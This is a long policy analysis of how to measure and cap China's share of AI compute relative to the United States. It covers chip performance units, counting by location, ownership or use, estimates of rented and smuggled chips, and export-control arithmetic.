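China has some reasons to accept a smaller share. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares China with the Soviet Union at the start of the SALT talks on nuclear weapons. The Soviets were slightly behind in delivery systems, and a freeze that kept them slightly behind was better than a race they might lose badly. Japan's Treaty Faction had reasoned similarly. Uncertainty about the future ratio could also help the two sides agree. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, American compute ranges from 3 to 17 times what Chinese companies can use. A ratio of 8 to 1 might appeal to Beijing if it expected 17 to 1 without a deal, and to Washington if it expected 3 to 1.

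But the Soviets were only slightly behind, while China has about a tenth of American compute and expects to catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy of accepting a lag in compute for about ten years while improving its chipmaking. Agreeing to stay at 10% permanently would mean giving up the chance to catch up. China also has about four times as many people as the United States, so at 10 to 1 each American would have roughly 40 times as much compute as each Chinese person.

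A cap on total compute may be the kind of limit Beijing would like least. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work). A country with that aim might agree not to train the largest models, but it would find it much harder to give up the chips that run ordinary models in factories, hospitals and offices.

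In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib also think Beijing will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. On this view, an imposed limit can be a step toward an agreed one, but only if Beijing believes Washington would relax the pressure in return.

Washington might not accept the terms. Friedman points out that Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Americans would find hardest to accept. If Washington kept a decisive advantage instead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Inspections can't resolve that objection, because they only check whether each side is keeping to the terms. Even some supporters of chip exports rule out selling more chips to China as a concession. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream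 of a “Tech West”*, wants America to export compute, "just not to China". Friedman would begin with smaller steps such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers, limited inspections of declared civilian data centres and conditional relief from export controls.

Even a fair split would leave open who decides when circumstances change. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A half a deal because the plan lacks real decision procedures. A ratio would also need them, for example to settle how to count a new kind of chip or what to do if one country missed its limit by 2%. Friedman reports that Plan A's own designers see about a 48% chance that their agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

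The official numbers so far, Moolenaar's 10% and 5% and Lutnick's "more than 50%", are for Washington to impose or pursue alone, not offers to Beijing. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in September House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed staying ahead of China. Chinese experts told the newspaper that both sides of the American debate over slowing down wanted to contain China.

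China takes part in some safety diplomacy. Euronews (2026) notes that it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and joined talks with Washington, while building its own standards and alliances. Agreeing that AI is dangerous commits Beijing to much less than accepting a fixed share. A Chinese official who proposed 10% could face the charge that Katō's faction made against Japan's negotiators, and an American who proposed 30% would have to explain why the country should give up most of its lead.

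## Counting different chips on one scale

A limit on China's share of compute needs a unit, whether Washington imposes the limit or Beijing agrees to it. Adding up a mixed stock of chips means weighting each type by its effectiveness. To find that weight, choose a property, such as processing speed, and divide the chip's value for it by the value for a reference chip, such as the B300. The country's total is then:

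total = n₁ × (p₁ ÷ p_ref) + n₂ × (p₂ ÷ p_ref) + …

Here n is the number of chips of each type, p is the chosen property and p_ref is its value for the reference chip. The choice of reference chip doesn't affect the ratio between two countries. For example, counting by speed in H200s instead of B300s would multiply both totals by about 2.5. The choice of property, however, can change the ratio a great deal.

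### Speed and memory bandwidth

Analysts mostly compare chips by processing speed or memory bandwidth, which is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. The table shows both for four chips.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Fraction of a B300 | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Fraction of a B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 8,000 | 1.00 |
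| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 0.40 | 4,800 | 0.60 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.06 | 4,000 | 0.50 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,504 | 0.30 | 3,200 | 0.40 |

The figures for the B300 and the 910C come from Blablová and Rahman, with their 16-bit speeds doubled for 8-bit work. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that the H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and better memory. The H20 figures are Nvidia's own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the H20 a degraded H200. Nvidia cut the chip's speed by 85% but its memory bandwidth by only a sixth.

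Suppose China had the following stock, which is invented:

| Chip | Number | B300 equivalents by speed | B300 equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| H200 | 200,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| H20 | 500,000 | 30,000 | 250,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 300,000 | 90,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 1,100,000 | 300,000 | 590,000 |

If the United States had 3 million B300s and nothing else, the ratio would be 10 to 1 by speed and about 5 to 1 by bandwidth. The H20s cause most of the difference because they make up 10% of China's total by speed but 42% by bandwidth.

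Bandwidth matters because a chip has to read a model's weights from memory each time it produces a word. If a model uses 50 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, the chip has to read 50 gigabytes per word. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read the weights 80 times a second, while a B300 can read them 160 times. For a single user, the B300 is therefore only twice as fast, although its processor is 17 times as fast.

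When a chip serves many people at once, one reading of the weights can produce a word for every user, so output grows with the number of users until the chip reaches its limit on operations per second. Each word takes about 100 billion operations, two for each weight, which limits an H20 to about 2,960 words a second. It reaches that limit at 37 users, while a B300 doesn't reach its own until it has more than 300. The H20 produces half as many words as the B300 with 20 users on each chip, but only about 6% as many with 300 users on each.

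Real systems fall between these cases. The chip also has to read the data it has stored about each user's conversation, so memory bandwidth matters more for long documents. IFP says that memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can run a model, while processing speed usually limits training.

In Pilz and Khan's December 2026 report, the American lead for the top five developers is about 10 to 1 by processing speed, but about 6.2 to 1 when the same chips are measured by memory bandwidth. H200s and 910Cs could explain part of the difference, since they have 1.3 to 1.5 times as much bandwidth relative to processing speed as a B300. The H20 has more than eight times as much, so even a modest number of H20s would have a large effect.

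A forecast in The Substrate put the chips China would acquire in 2026 at the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s if used for training, or 670,000 if used for running models. The 90% confidence range for the training figure was 150,000 to 600,000. The forecast expected legal imports of H200s to supply about 60% of the total and Huawei's Chinese-made chips about 25%, with the rest coming from smuggling and from Ascends made abroad through proxies. The expected H200 imports now look too high, given how few reached China before Nvidia stopped selling them. Counting the chips by their use for running models rather than training doubles the estimate, but the uncertainty about how many chips China would get is larger.

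### How number formats inflate TPP

TPP, the export rules' measure, multiplies a chip's speed by bit length so that the chip doesn't score higher just because it works with numbers that have fewer bits. If halving the bit length doubles the speed, TPP stays the same.

The B300 breaks this pattern because, according to IFP, it does 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. Its TPP is therefore about 40,000 at 8 bits (5,000 × 8) but 60,000 at 4 bits (15,000 × 4), and the rules use the higher figure. The 910C can't do 4-bit arithmetic, so its TPP stays at about 12,000. The 910C has 30% of the B300's 8-bit speed but only 20% of its TPP.

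The term "B300 equivalent" can hide which measure of performance was used to compare chips. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that China would make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, and converted these to 55,000 B300 equivalents. That ratio of five 910Cs to one B300 matches the chips' total processing performance (TPP). The same 910Cs would equal about 83,000 B300s by 8-bit speed and 110,000 by memory bandwidth.

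The national ratio varies just as much. In that October 2025 report, IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. Two months later, its estimate for the same case was 21 times if Blackwell chips were counted at their 8-bit speed and 49 times at their 4-bit speed. Switching from TPP to 8-bit speed would produce about the same drop as the one from 31 to 21.

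The right figure depends on how companies use their chips. In December 2025, IFP knew of no leading company that trained large models in a way that benefited from Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic, though some were exploring 4-bit work. IFP also noted that an H200 can get part of the benefit when running a model by storing weights in 4 bits and calculating in 8. The B300's TPP will describe its real advantage better as companies learn to do more in 4 bits.

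TPP may also explain why The Substrate's two figures are so far apart. An H200 has 26% of a B300's TPP but 60% of its bandwidth, so a stock made up mostly of H200s would look roughly twice as large measured by bandwidth as by TPP.

### What peak figures leave out

All of these measures describe what a chip can do at its best. The work a country actually gets from its chips is closer to:

work done = peak capacity × fraction of peak speed reached × fraction of time in use

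Chips reach different fractions of their peak speed, partly because of software. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which the H100 reached 70% to 75% of its peak on large 16-bit multiplications, and a DeepSeek test in which the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. They take this to mean 60% of the H100's peak, which would be about 80% of the 910C's own peak. But if DeepSeek compared the two chips' measured speeds, the 910C reached 56% to 60% of its peak. That would cut the computing power counted for every 910C in China by about a quarter.

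Chips in a large cluster also spend time waiting for data from one another. Nvidia's NVLink connections carry up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with 64 for the standard connection used with the 910C. Huawei has since linked 384 of the chips with its own network, in a system called CloudMatrix, but Blablová and Rahman put its bandwidth at less than half of NVLink's. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, describes network congestion and communication overhead as reasons faster chips alone are no longer enough for the largest clusters anywhere.

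Clusters lose more time to failures as they grow. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 55 a day. Matching the speed of one B300 takes more than three 910Cs, so a Huawei cluster of equal capacity would have more than three times as many failures even if its chips were just as reliable. IFP says Huawei's chips are less reliable. Factory defects affect how many chips China can make, but they shouldn't reduce the count of those already in use.

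An analyst who counts chips on delivery will include some that aren't running yet because they lack power. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports that SpaceXAI is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems fully online. China generates several times as much electricity as the United States, but its chips need more of it for the same processing. IFP found that CloudMatrix does 2.5 times less processing per watt than Nvidia's best Blackwell servers.

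Old chips complicate the comparison only slightly. IFP found that companies had used each recent chip generation to train leading models for about four years, and expected that period to shorten because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year. If a country's total compute triples every year, the chips it had four years ago make up about 1% of its present stock, or about 6% if the total doubles every year. Leaving out old chips would therefore shift the ratio slightly in favor of the faster-growing country.

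The fraction of time that chips are in use could matter much more. Suppose American companies kept 10 million B300 equivalents busy half the time, while Chinese companies, being short of chips, kept 1 million busy 80% of the time. American companies would have 10 times the capacity but do about 6 times the work.

Testing chips on real jobs would capture some of this, but the result would depend on the job. Nvidia advertised its Blackwell systems as 30 times as good as the H200 at running models. IFP found that this figure compared a best case for Blackwell with a worst case for the H200, and ignored the H200's lower price. It estimated that the two were nearly equal per dollar for many jobs, and that Blackwell was up to five times better for the jobs that suited it most.

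### Choosing a unit

An analyst comparing how fast each country can train and test new models should use 8-bit speed, at least until companies do most of that work in 4 bits. Memory bandwidth is usually better for comparing how many users or AI workers each country can support, though speed also matters when each chip serves many users. Parrack's point that nine times the chips could run about nine times as many AI workers holds only if both countries have a similar mix of chips. If the American lead is 10 to 1 by speed and 6 to 1 by bandwidth, the lead in AI workers is probably between the two.

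TPP suits export law because a laboratory can test it and exporters already have to calculate it. Correcting for software or time in use would make the count more realistic, but officials would have to rely on information that Chinese companies have strong reason to withhold. A crude measure that both sides can check may therefore be better for a legal limit than a more accurate one.

The unit also has to stay the same over time. If officials switched from 8-bit speed to TPP, a 910C would count as 20% of a B300 instead of 30%, and a cap could allow more sales without any change in either country's chips.

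### Chips designed around a limit

Once regulations use a unit to restrict chips, chipmakers can design products that score low on it and well on everything else. The first American chip controls, in October 2022, applied to fast chips that also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept the H100's 8-bit speed, slowed its links and sold the result in China as the H800. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, DeepSeek trained state-of-the-art models on American chips it could buy legally because Washington was slow to restrict them.

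BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test for links with limits on TPP and performance density. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the controls began for a chip of its performance density. The rule didn't limit memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100 has. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) describes buying chips made to comply with the controls and renting chips abroad as China's two routes to Nvidia compute, and reports that both are running short.

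A cap on China's total compute would stop some of these tricks. Nvidia's proposed B30A, which Trump declined to approve for sale to China, would have had half the B300's performance at about half the price. A buyer could get around a per-chip performance limit by ordering twice as many B30As, but two of them would count the same as one B300 toward the cap.

A cap based on a single measure would not stop companies from selling chips that are weak only on that measure. In the earlier example of a 10% cap, American companies had room to sell China 300,000 B300 equivalents. If the cap counted 8-bit speed, they could sell 750,000 H200s, with the memory bandwidth of 450,000 B300s, or about 5 million H20s, with the bandwidth of 2.5 million B300s. If the cap counted bandwidth instead, a chip with the B300's speed and half its bandwidth would count as half a B300, so companies could sell 600,000 of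 them and give China twice the intended training capacity.

One remedy is to measure China's total by both speed and bandwidth and apply the cap to whichever share is higher. This would be stricter than either measure alone. If Pilz and Khan's figures held for the whole country, China would be at a 10% cap by speed but well over it by bandwidth, and American companies could sell it no chips.

BIS's January 2026 rule does something similar for individual chips by capping both TPP and memory bandwidth. The bandwidth cap covers memory outside the chip's package, so a designer can't avoid the limit by moving the memory there. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the ceiling of 21,000, which suggests that BIS fitted the TPP limit to an existing chip.

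The B30A shows how a designer might still try to get under the ceilings. It would have half of a B300's bandwidth, or 4,000 gigabytes a second, which is well within the bandwidth limit, and half of its 8-bit TPP, or about 20,000, which is just within the TPP limit. Only 4-bit arithmetic, which raises the TPP to about 30,000, would disqualify the chip, and Nvidia could presumably disable that. But the rule covers only chips already on sale in America when BIS published it, and its 50% cap would give a chip made only for China no allowance, because the chip would have no American sales.

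The November 2026 rule on remote access returns to a single measure. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is equivalent to 200 B300s or about 760 H200s, but the H200s have more than twice as much memory bandwidth in total. An operator who wants to run models for Chinese customers without needing a licence may therefore do better with the older H200.

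## Deciding whose compute counts

Even after agreeing on a unit, officials have to decide which country each chip counts toward. In 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rented 2,304 Nvidia B200s in Norway from Nscale, a British cloud company. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, cites a *Financial Times* report that ByteDance accounted for nearly 75% of Nscale's sales that year. An American company designed these chips, a British one owned them, and a Chinese one used them without having to bring them into China.

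A country's compute could mean:

- the chips inside its borders, whoever owns them (a count by location);
- the chips its companies and government own, wherever they are (by ownership);
- the chips its companies can use, including the ones they rent (by use);
- the chips available to its leading AI laboratories (by laboratory).

The table shows which country's total includes various chips. A count by laboratory follows the last column but excludes users that aren't leading AI developers.

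| Chips | By location | By ownership | By use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Huawei chips in China | China | China | China |
| Nscale's chips in Norway, rented to ByteDance | neither | neither | China |
| Oracle's chips in Malaysia, rented to ByteDance | neither | US | China |
| An American company's chips in Ireland, rented to another American company | neither | US | US |
| A Chinese company's chips in Virginia, used from China | US | China | China |

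The Virginia case is plausible, since Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The best way to count compute depends on what an official is worried about. Counting by location is a good guide to what China would keep in a crisis, because Washington can order Oracle to stop serving ByteDance but can't switch off chips in Shenzhen. Counting by user is a better guide to the models Chinese companies can build and run this year. Counting by laboratory is useful for judging a race to build the best model, but it leaves out everyone else who runs AI, and Beijing could order other companies to hand over their chips. Counting by owner is more practical because many companies publish accounts. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using company statements, financial disclosures and analysts' estimates. But a count by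 owner doesn't show who is using the chips that Oracle owns.

Chinese companies could avoid a cap on compute located in China by expanding in Malaysia, a cap on compute they own by renting instead of buying, and a cap on the top five laboratories by moving chips to a sixth company. A cap on the compute they use would cover all three cases, but use is the hardest of the four to measure.

### Three ratios for the same year

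In their December 2026 report, Pilz and Khan projected that the American lead in compute at the end of 2026 would be 11 to 1 by location, 8.1 to 1 by the home country of the user, and about 10 to 1 for the top five developers in each country. They estimated that about 670,000 B300 equivalents, a third of the compute Chinese companies can use, are outside China.

If 670,000 B300 equivalents are a third of what Chinese companies can use, their total is about 2 million, of which about 1.3 million are in China. Multiplying by the ratios gives nearly 15 million in the United States and about 16 million available to American users. Counting compute by who uses it instead of where it is therefore adds about a tenth to the American total and half to the Chinese one, which is why the ratio falls.

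Pilz and Khan estimate an 80% chance that America's top five developers have between 6 and 18 times as much compute as China's top five. If the national ratios are about as uncertain, the gap between 11 to 1 and 8.1 to 1 is smaller than the likely error in either. Better data could reduce that error, but the two counts would still differ because they measure different things.

Published ratios may disagree partly because they differ in whose compute they count. In November 2026 Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution, that the United States had roughly seven times as much compute as China. Parrack had put the ratio at 9 to 1 two weeks earlier. On Pilz and Khan's figures, dividing the compute inside the United States by all the compute Chinese companies can use, wherever it is, gives about 7 to 1. Rhodium Group counts compute this way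 in its scenarios, which put the ratio at 6 or 7 to 1 in 2027 unless Washington enforces its controls much more strictly.

The US lead is far smaller when measured by data-centre capacity instead of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data-centre sites and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 gigawatts in the United States, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. But these totals cover data centres of all kinds, and a gigawatt of ordinary servers or older Chinese chips does much less AI work than a gigawatt of Blackwells. The paper also found that published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15, even though data centres are relatively visible.

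### The proposed caps under each count

How compute is counted matters most when China is close to a cap, as it is to Moolenaar's 10% cap. The table applies his two limits to Pilz and Khan's projections. Its last row uses the totals worked out above to approximate the count in his SCALE Act.

| Count | US to China | China's share | 10% cap | 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 11 to 1 | 9% | under | over |
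| By use | 8.1 to 1 | 12% | over | over |
| Top five developers | 10 to 1 | 10% | at the cap | over |
| SCALE Act | about 7 to 1 | 14% | over | over |

If a 10% cap counts compute by location, American companies could still sell China about 130,000 B300 equivalents, or some 330,000 H200s. If it counts compute by use, China would already be about 380,000 B300 equivalents over the limit, and American companies could sell it nothing. The counting method could therefore determine whether an official approves a shipment, even if nobody disputes the facts about China's chips. The looser targets Phillips-Robins and Tan suggested in AI Frontiers are nearly as sensitive to this choice. China is within the 9 to 1 limit by location but over it by use. It is within the 8 to 1 limit by either method, though by use the margin is so narrow that a small error would reverse the result.

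Moolenaar's two proposals also count compute differently. His 2025 letter comes closest to counting it by location. His 2026 bill combines location with use, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia add to the Chinese total, but an American company's data centre in Ireland adds nothing to the American total. This method raises China's measured share by about half. Because the bill also halves the cap, it is roughly three times as strict as the letter, although only the change in the cap is obvious.

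A 5% cap would block sales under every count in the table, except perhaps a count by ownership. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts China's projected ownership in 2026 at less than 5% of America's. That figure may cover only the chips each country gains during the year, since it is hard to reconcile with estimates of the whole stock. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk tried to count China's chips from every source and found about 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside the country, using data that mostly ran to the end of 2025. That was already 11% of the 16 million that King attributes to American cloud companies.

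The choice also affects which policies appear to work. If Washington ended all Chinese use of chips abroad, the ratio by use would rise from 8.1 to 1 to about 12 to 1. If Chinese companies instead doubled their use of chips abroad, it would fall to about 6 to 1. The ratio by location would stay at 11 to 1 in both cases, so an official enforcing a cap by location would have no reason to prefer either outcome.

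### Rented chips

In ChinaTalk's count, much of China's compute comes from sources that are hard to observe. The count converts chips to H100 equivalents by their 8-bit speed, so a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

| Source | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
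| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented or used abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the easiest to count. Nvidia is a public company that reports its revenue, and it designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so sales of those chips are a good guide to how many China bought. Chinese chipmakers also report shipments, though the real speed of their chips is less certain. More than half of the total comes from smuggling and remote access, which ChinaTalk had to estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, a computer draws a random value for each unknown from a range the analyst thinks plausible, adds up the result, and repeats this many thousands of times.

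For chips abroad, the sizes of particular projects were unknown. The largest was a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and others in Southeast Asia served Tencent and Alibaba. ChinaTalk set further ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia from tender documents and other reports, then multiplied the sum to allow for undiscovered deals. Nobody can check that multiplier until those deals are found. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

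Nick Corvino checked the total in a companion ChinaTalk article of the same name, working backwards from the compute China would need to train and run its models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million, which is some reassurance because the two analysts hadn't shared their numbers. But Corvino called his method less precise and conceded that they might both be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

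As another check, a reader of the first article cited a speech in which a Chinese government official put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit operations, this equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million inside China. If he meant 8-bit operations, it equals about 800,000.

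King estimated upper and lower bounds for how much compute Chinese companies rent. Chip companies sold about 20 million H100 equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the chips set aside for America's leading laboratories leaves about 11 million. After sorting through the buyers that Epoch AI's data group together as "Other", King estimated that about 9 million were available to rent, which is the upper bound. The lower bound is 670,000, the amount that journalists and other public sources indicate Chinese companies are using.

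If we take ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for the chips inside China and treat all other chips in the world as American, the floor gives a ratio of about 7 to 1 by use, and the ceiling gives slightly less than 1 to 1. Nobody believes the ceiling, because it would mean that Chinese companies had rented every available chip, but it shows how little the public record rules out. King thinks the true figure is probably near the floor if the reports are accurate.

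Pilz and Khan also give a figure of 670,000 for chips abroad, but they count in B300 equivalents, so their figure is about 2.5 times King's lower bound. Their projection is for the end of 2026 and King was writing in May, so growth could explain part of the difference. Pilz and Khan's figure is also within ChinaTalk's range, and in both estimates about a third of China's usable compute is abroad.

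Individual deals suggest that the total could grow quickly. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a $1.2 billion agreement in December 2025 that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company. Those chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, or more than 5% of King's floor. Tan adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts. American law generally allowed such rentals when he wrote, before the November 2026 rule on remote access.

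Some analysts would give rented chips less weight. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But during training, most data moves between chips in the same building, so a short delay between Beijing and Malaysia hardly matters. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. A better reason to discount rented chips is that the US government or the company renting them out can cut off access. That makes them less dependable than chips in China, though they are just as useful while access lasts.

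### Smuggled chips

Feith's figure of about 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI reached it by estimating the flow of smuggled chips at both ends.

At the exporting end, Epoch AI collected indictments and news reports about chips that left the legal supply chain. These cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. The largest involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through a front company. Epoch AI reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It considered detection rates from 10% to 80%, so every 100,000 smuggled chips detected could mean a true number anywhere from 125,000 to 1 million. The central estimate from this method was 530,000.

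At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, some handling a few dozen chips a month and others thousands at a time. For 2024, Epoch assumed roughly 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The low figures multiply to fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ones to 1.8 million, though neither extreme is likely. With an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, this method gave a central estimate of 700,000 chips.

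The combined 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the AI compute inside China would be smuggled. The two methods share some cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were fully independent.

Converting chips into a common unit adds to the disagreement between analysts. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's by count (466,000 against 378,000) but 47% higher in H100 equivalents, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

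SemiAnalysis has a larger figure. According to Nanos and colleagues, its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. How many chips that is depends on the model. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. If the chips were all B300s needing 2 kilowatts each, the same power would run 750,000, equivalent to 1.9 million H100s. Both H100 totals are well above Epoch AI's central estimate, but SemiAnalysis published its figure late in 2026, so it may include another year of smuggling.

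The range is about 430,000 to 750,000 B300 equivalents, or 3% to 5% of the American total implied by Pilz and Khan's location ratio. Smuggled chips alone might therefore fill the SCALE Act's 5% allowance, even if China made no chips and bought none legally.

SemiAnalysis says it has consistently seen more GPUs leave the supply chain than turn up in data centres outside China. Its public evidence is a mismatch in customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending it. Taiwan records the next country a server goes to, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's figures but not in Taiwan's figures for China. The same customs code also covers ordinary servers, which are legal to export, but the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 had an average price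 of $350,000 to $450,000, which SemiAnalysis thinks only AI servers could explain.

It values this trade at at least $11 billion or so in 2026. A commentary on Huang's testimony, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), gives a similar figure of $10 billion for restricted chips in Chinese hands. At the rate in Epoch AI's Supermicro case, where $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100 equivalents, $11 billion would buy roughly 620,000. Those chips would account for between a third and just over half of the 1.5 gigawatts. The customs records are good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but the rest of the estimate depends on private sources and data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

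### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to classify even a known set of chips. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, as possibly diverted, but its model allows for none of them having reached China. Some could have been in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit.

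If smugglers took all 50,000 chips to China, any national count would include them in China's total. The 86,000 that Nvidia found are in Southeast Asia, so a count by location would leave them out. But American officials were investigating Megaspeed for supplying compute to Chinese customers, and if those customers rented all 86,000, a count by use would include them too. Megaspeed could therefore add nothing to China's compute, or 50,000 chips, or 136,000. The figure depends on which definition Congress chooses, which it hasn't yet done, and on facts that investigators haven't publicly established.

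Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the department delayed action against Megaspeed for months. On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of foreign buyers that need special permission for American technology.

None of this proves that the missing chips went to China. But Nvidia both sold and counted the chips, and an official enforcing a cap would want someone other than the seller to count them.

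### Secret capacity and better counts

Neither government publishes a list of its classified AI computers. *US vs China*, an anonymous website, gives a lead of 7 or 8 to 1 based on known clusters. It leaves out classified government compute, covers only about 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance, and describes its ratio as indicative. These data are too limited to support any estimate of how much compute the two militaries have.

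Secret computers distort some counts more than others. If the Chinese army bought 50,000 Ascend chips from Huawei, an estimate based on Huawei's production would include them even if nobody knew where they were. A count of known data centres would miss them, and so would a count of only the leading laboratories' chips. Secret clusters of smuggled or rented chips are harder to find because production figures for Chinese factories don't help. Intelligence agencies can look for them using satellite images, power use and intercepted messages, but a court or a foreign inspector might never see that evidence.

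Most of the missing information is already in someone's records. Nvidia and the server makers know where they shipped each system, Chinese customs officials know what arrived through official channels, and cloud companies know whom they bill. ChinaTalk wants the US government to make cloud companies report who their customers are, through a "know your customer" rule like the one the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. Such a rule would probably narrow the range of estimates for rented chips, the largest item in ChinaTalk's count, more than any other single step.

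The rule would have to account for who owns the customer named on the contract. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale's customer in Norway was formally Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Nscale did not mention ByteDance in its filings to sell shares in the United States, and a supporting document listed only Spring as a significant customer. If a cloud company reported the country where each customer was registered, ByteDance's 2,304 chips would count as Singapore's.

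## Whether export policy can hold a ratio steady

If Congress chose a unit for comparing chips, a rule for whose chips count and a target of 10 to 1, BIS would still have to work out how many chips American companies could sell China each year. Those sales are the only part of the ratio BIS controls directly. The rest depends on how fast American companies build data centres and how many chips China makes, smuggles and rents.

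### How many sales a target allows

The earlier formula for the room under a cap combined all of China's other sources of chips. Separating them, and allowing for chips that wear out, gives:

permitted sales = (U ÷ R) − (K + D + M + A)

U is the American installed base at the end of the year and R is the target ratio, so U ÷ R is the most compute China may have. K is the part of China's present compute that will still be working, including chips it already rents. D is China's domestic output during the year, M is the chips it smuggles in and A is the compute it adds by renting.

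In an invented example, China has 1.8 million B300 equivalents from earlier years, makes 0.3 million, smuggles in 0.2 million and rents 0.2 million, for a total of 2.5 million before any American company sells it a chip. The table shows how much American companies could then sell to China under a 10 to 1 target, for three sizes of the American compute base.

| | US reaches 30 | US reaches 25 | US reaches 20 |
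|---|---|---|---|
| China's limit | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| China's compute without American sales | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Permitted sales | 0.5 | 0 | none (0.5 over) |
| Resulting ratio | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

China's allowance rises with American compute, so Nvidia could sell more chips to China when US data center construction boomed and fewer when it slumped.

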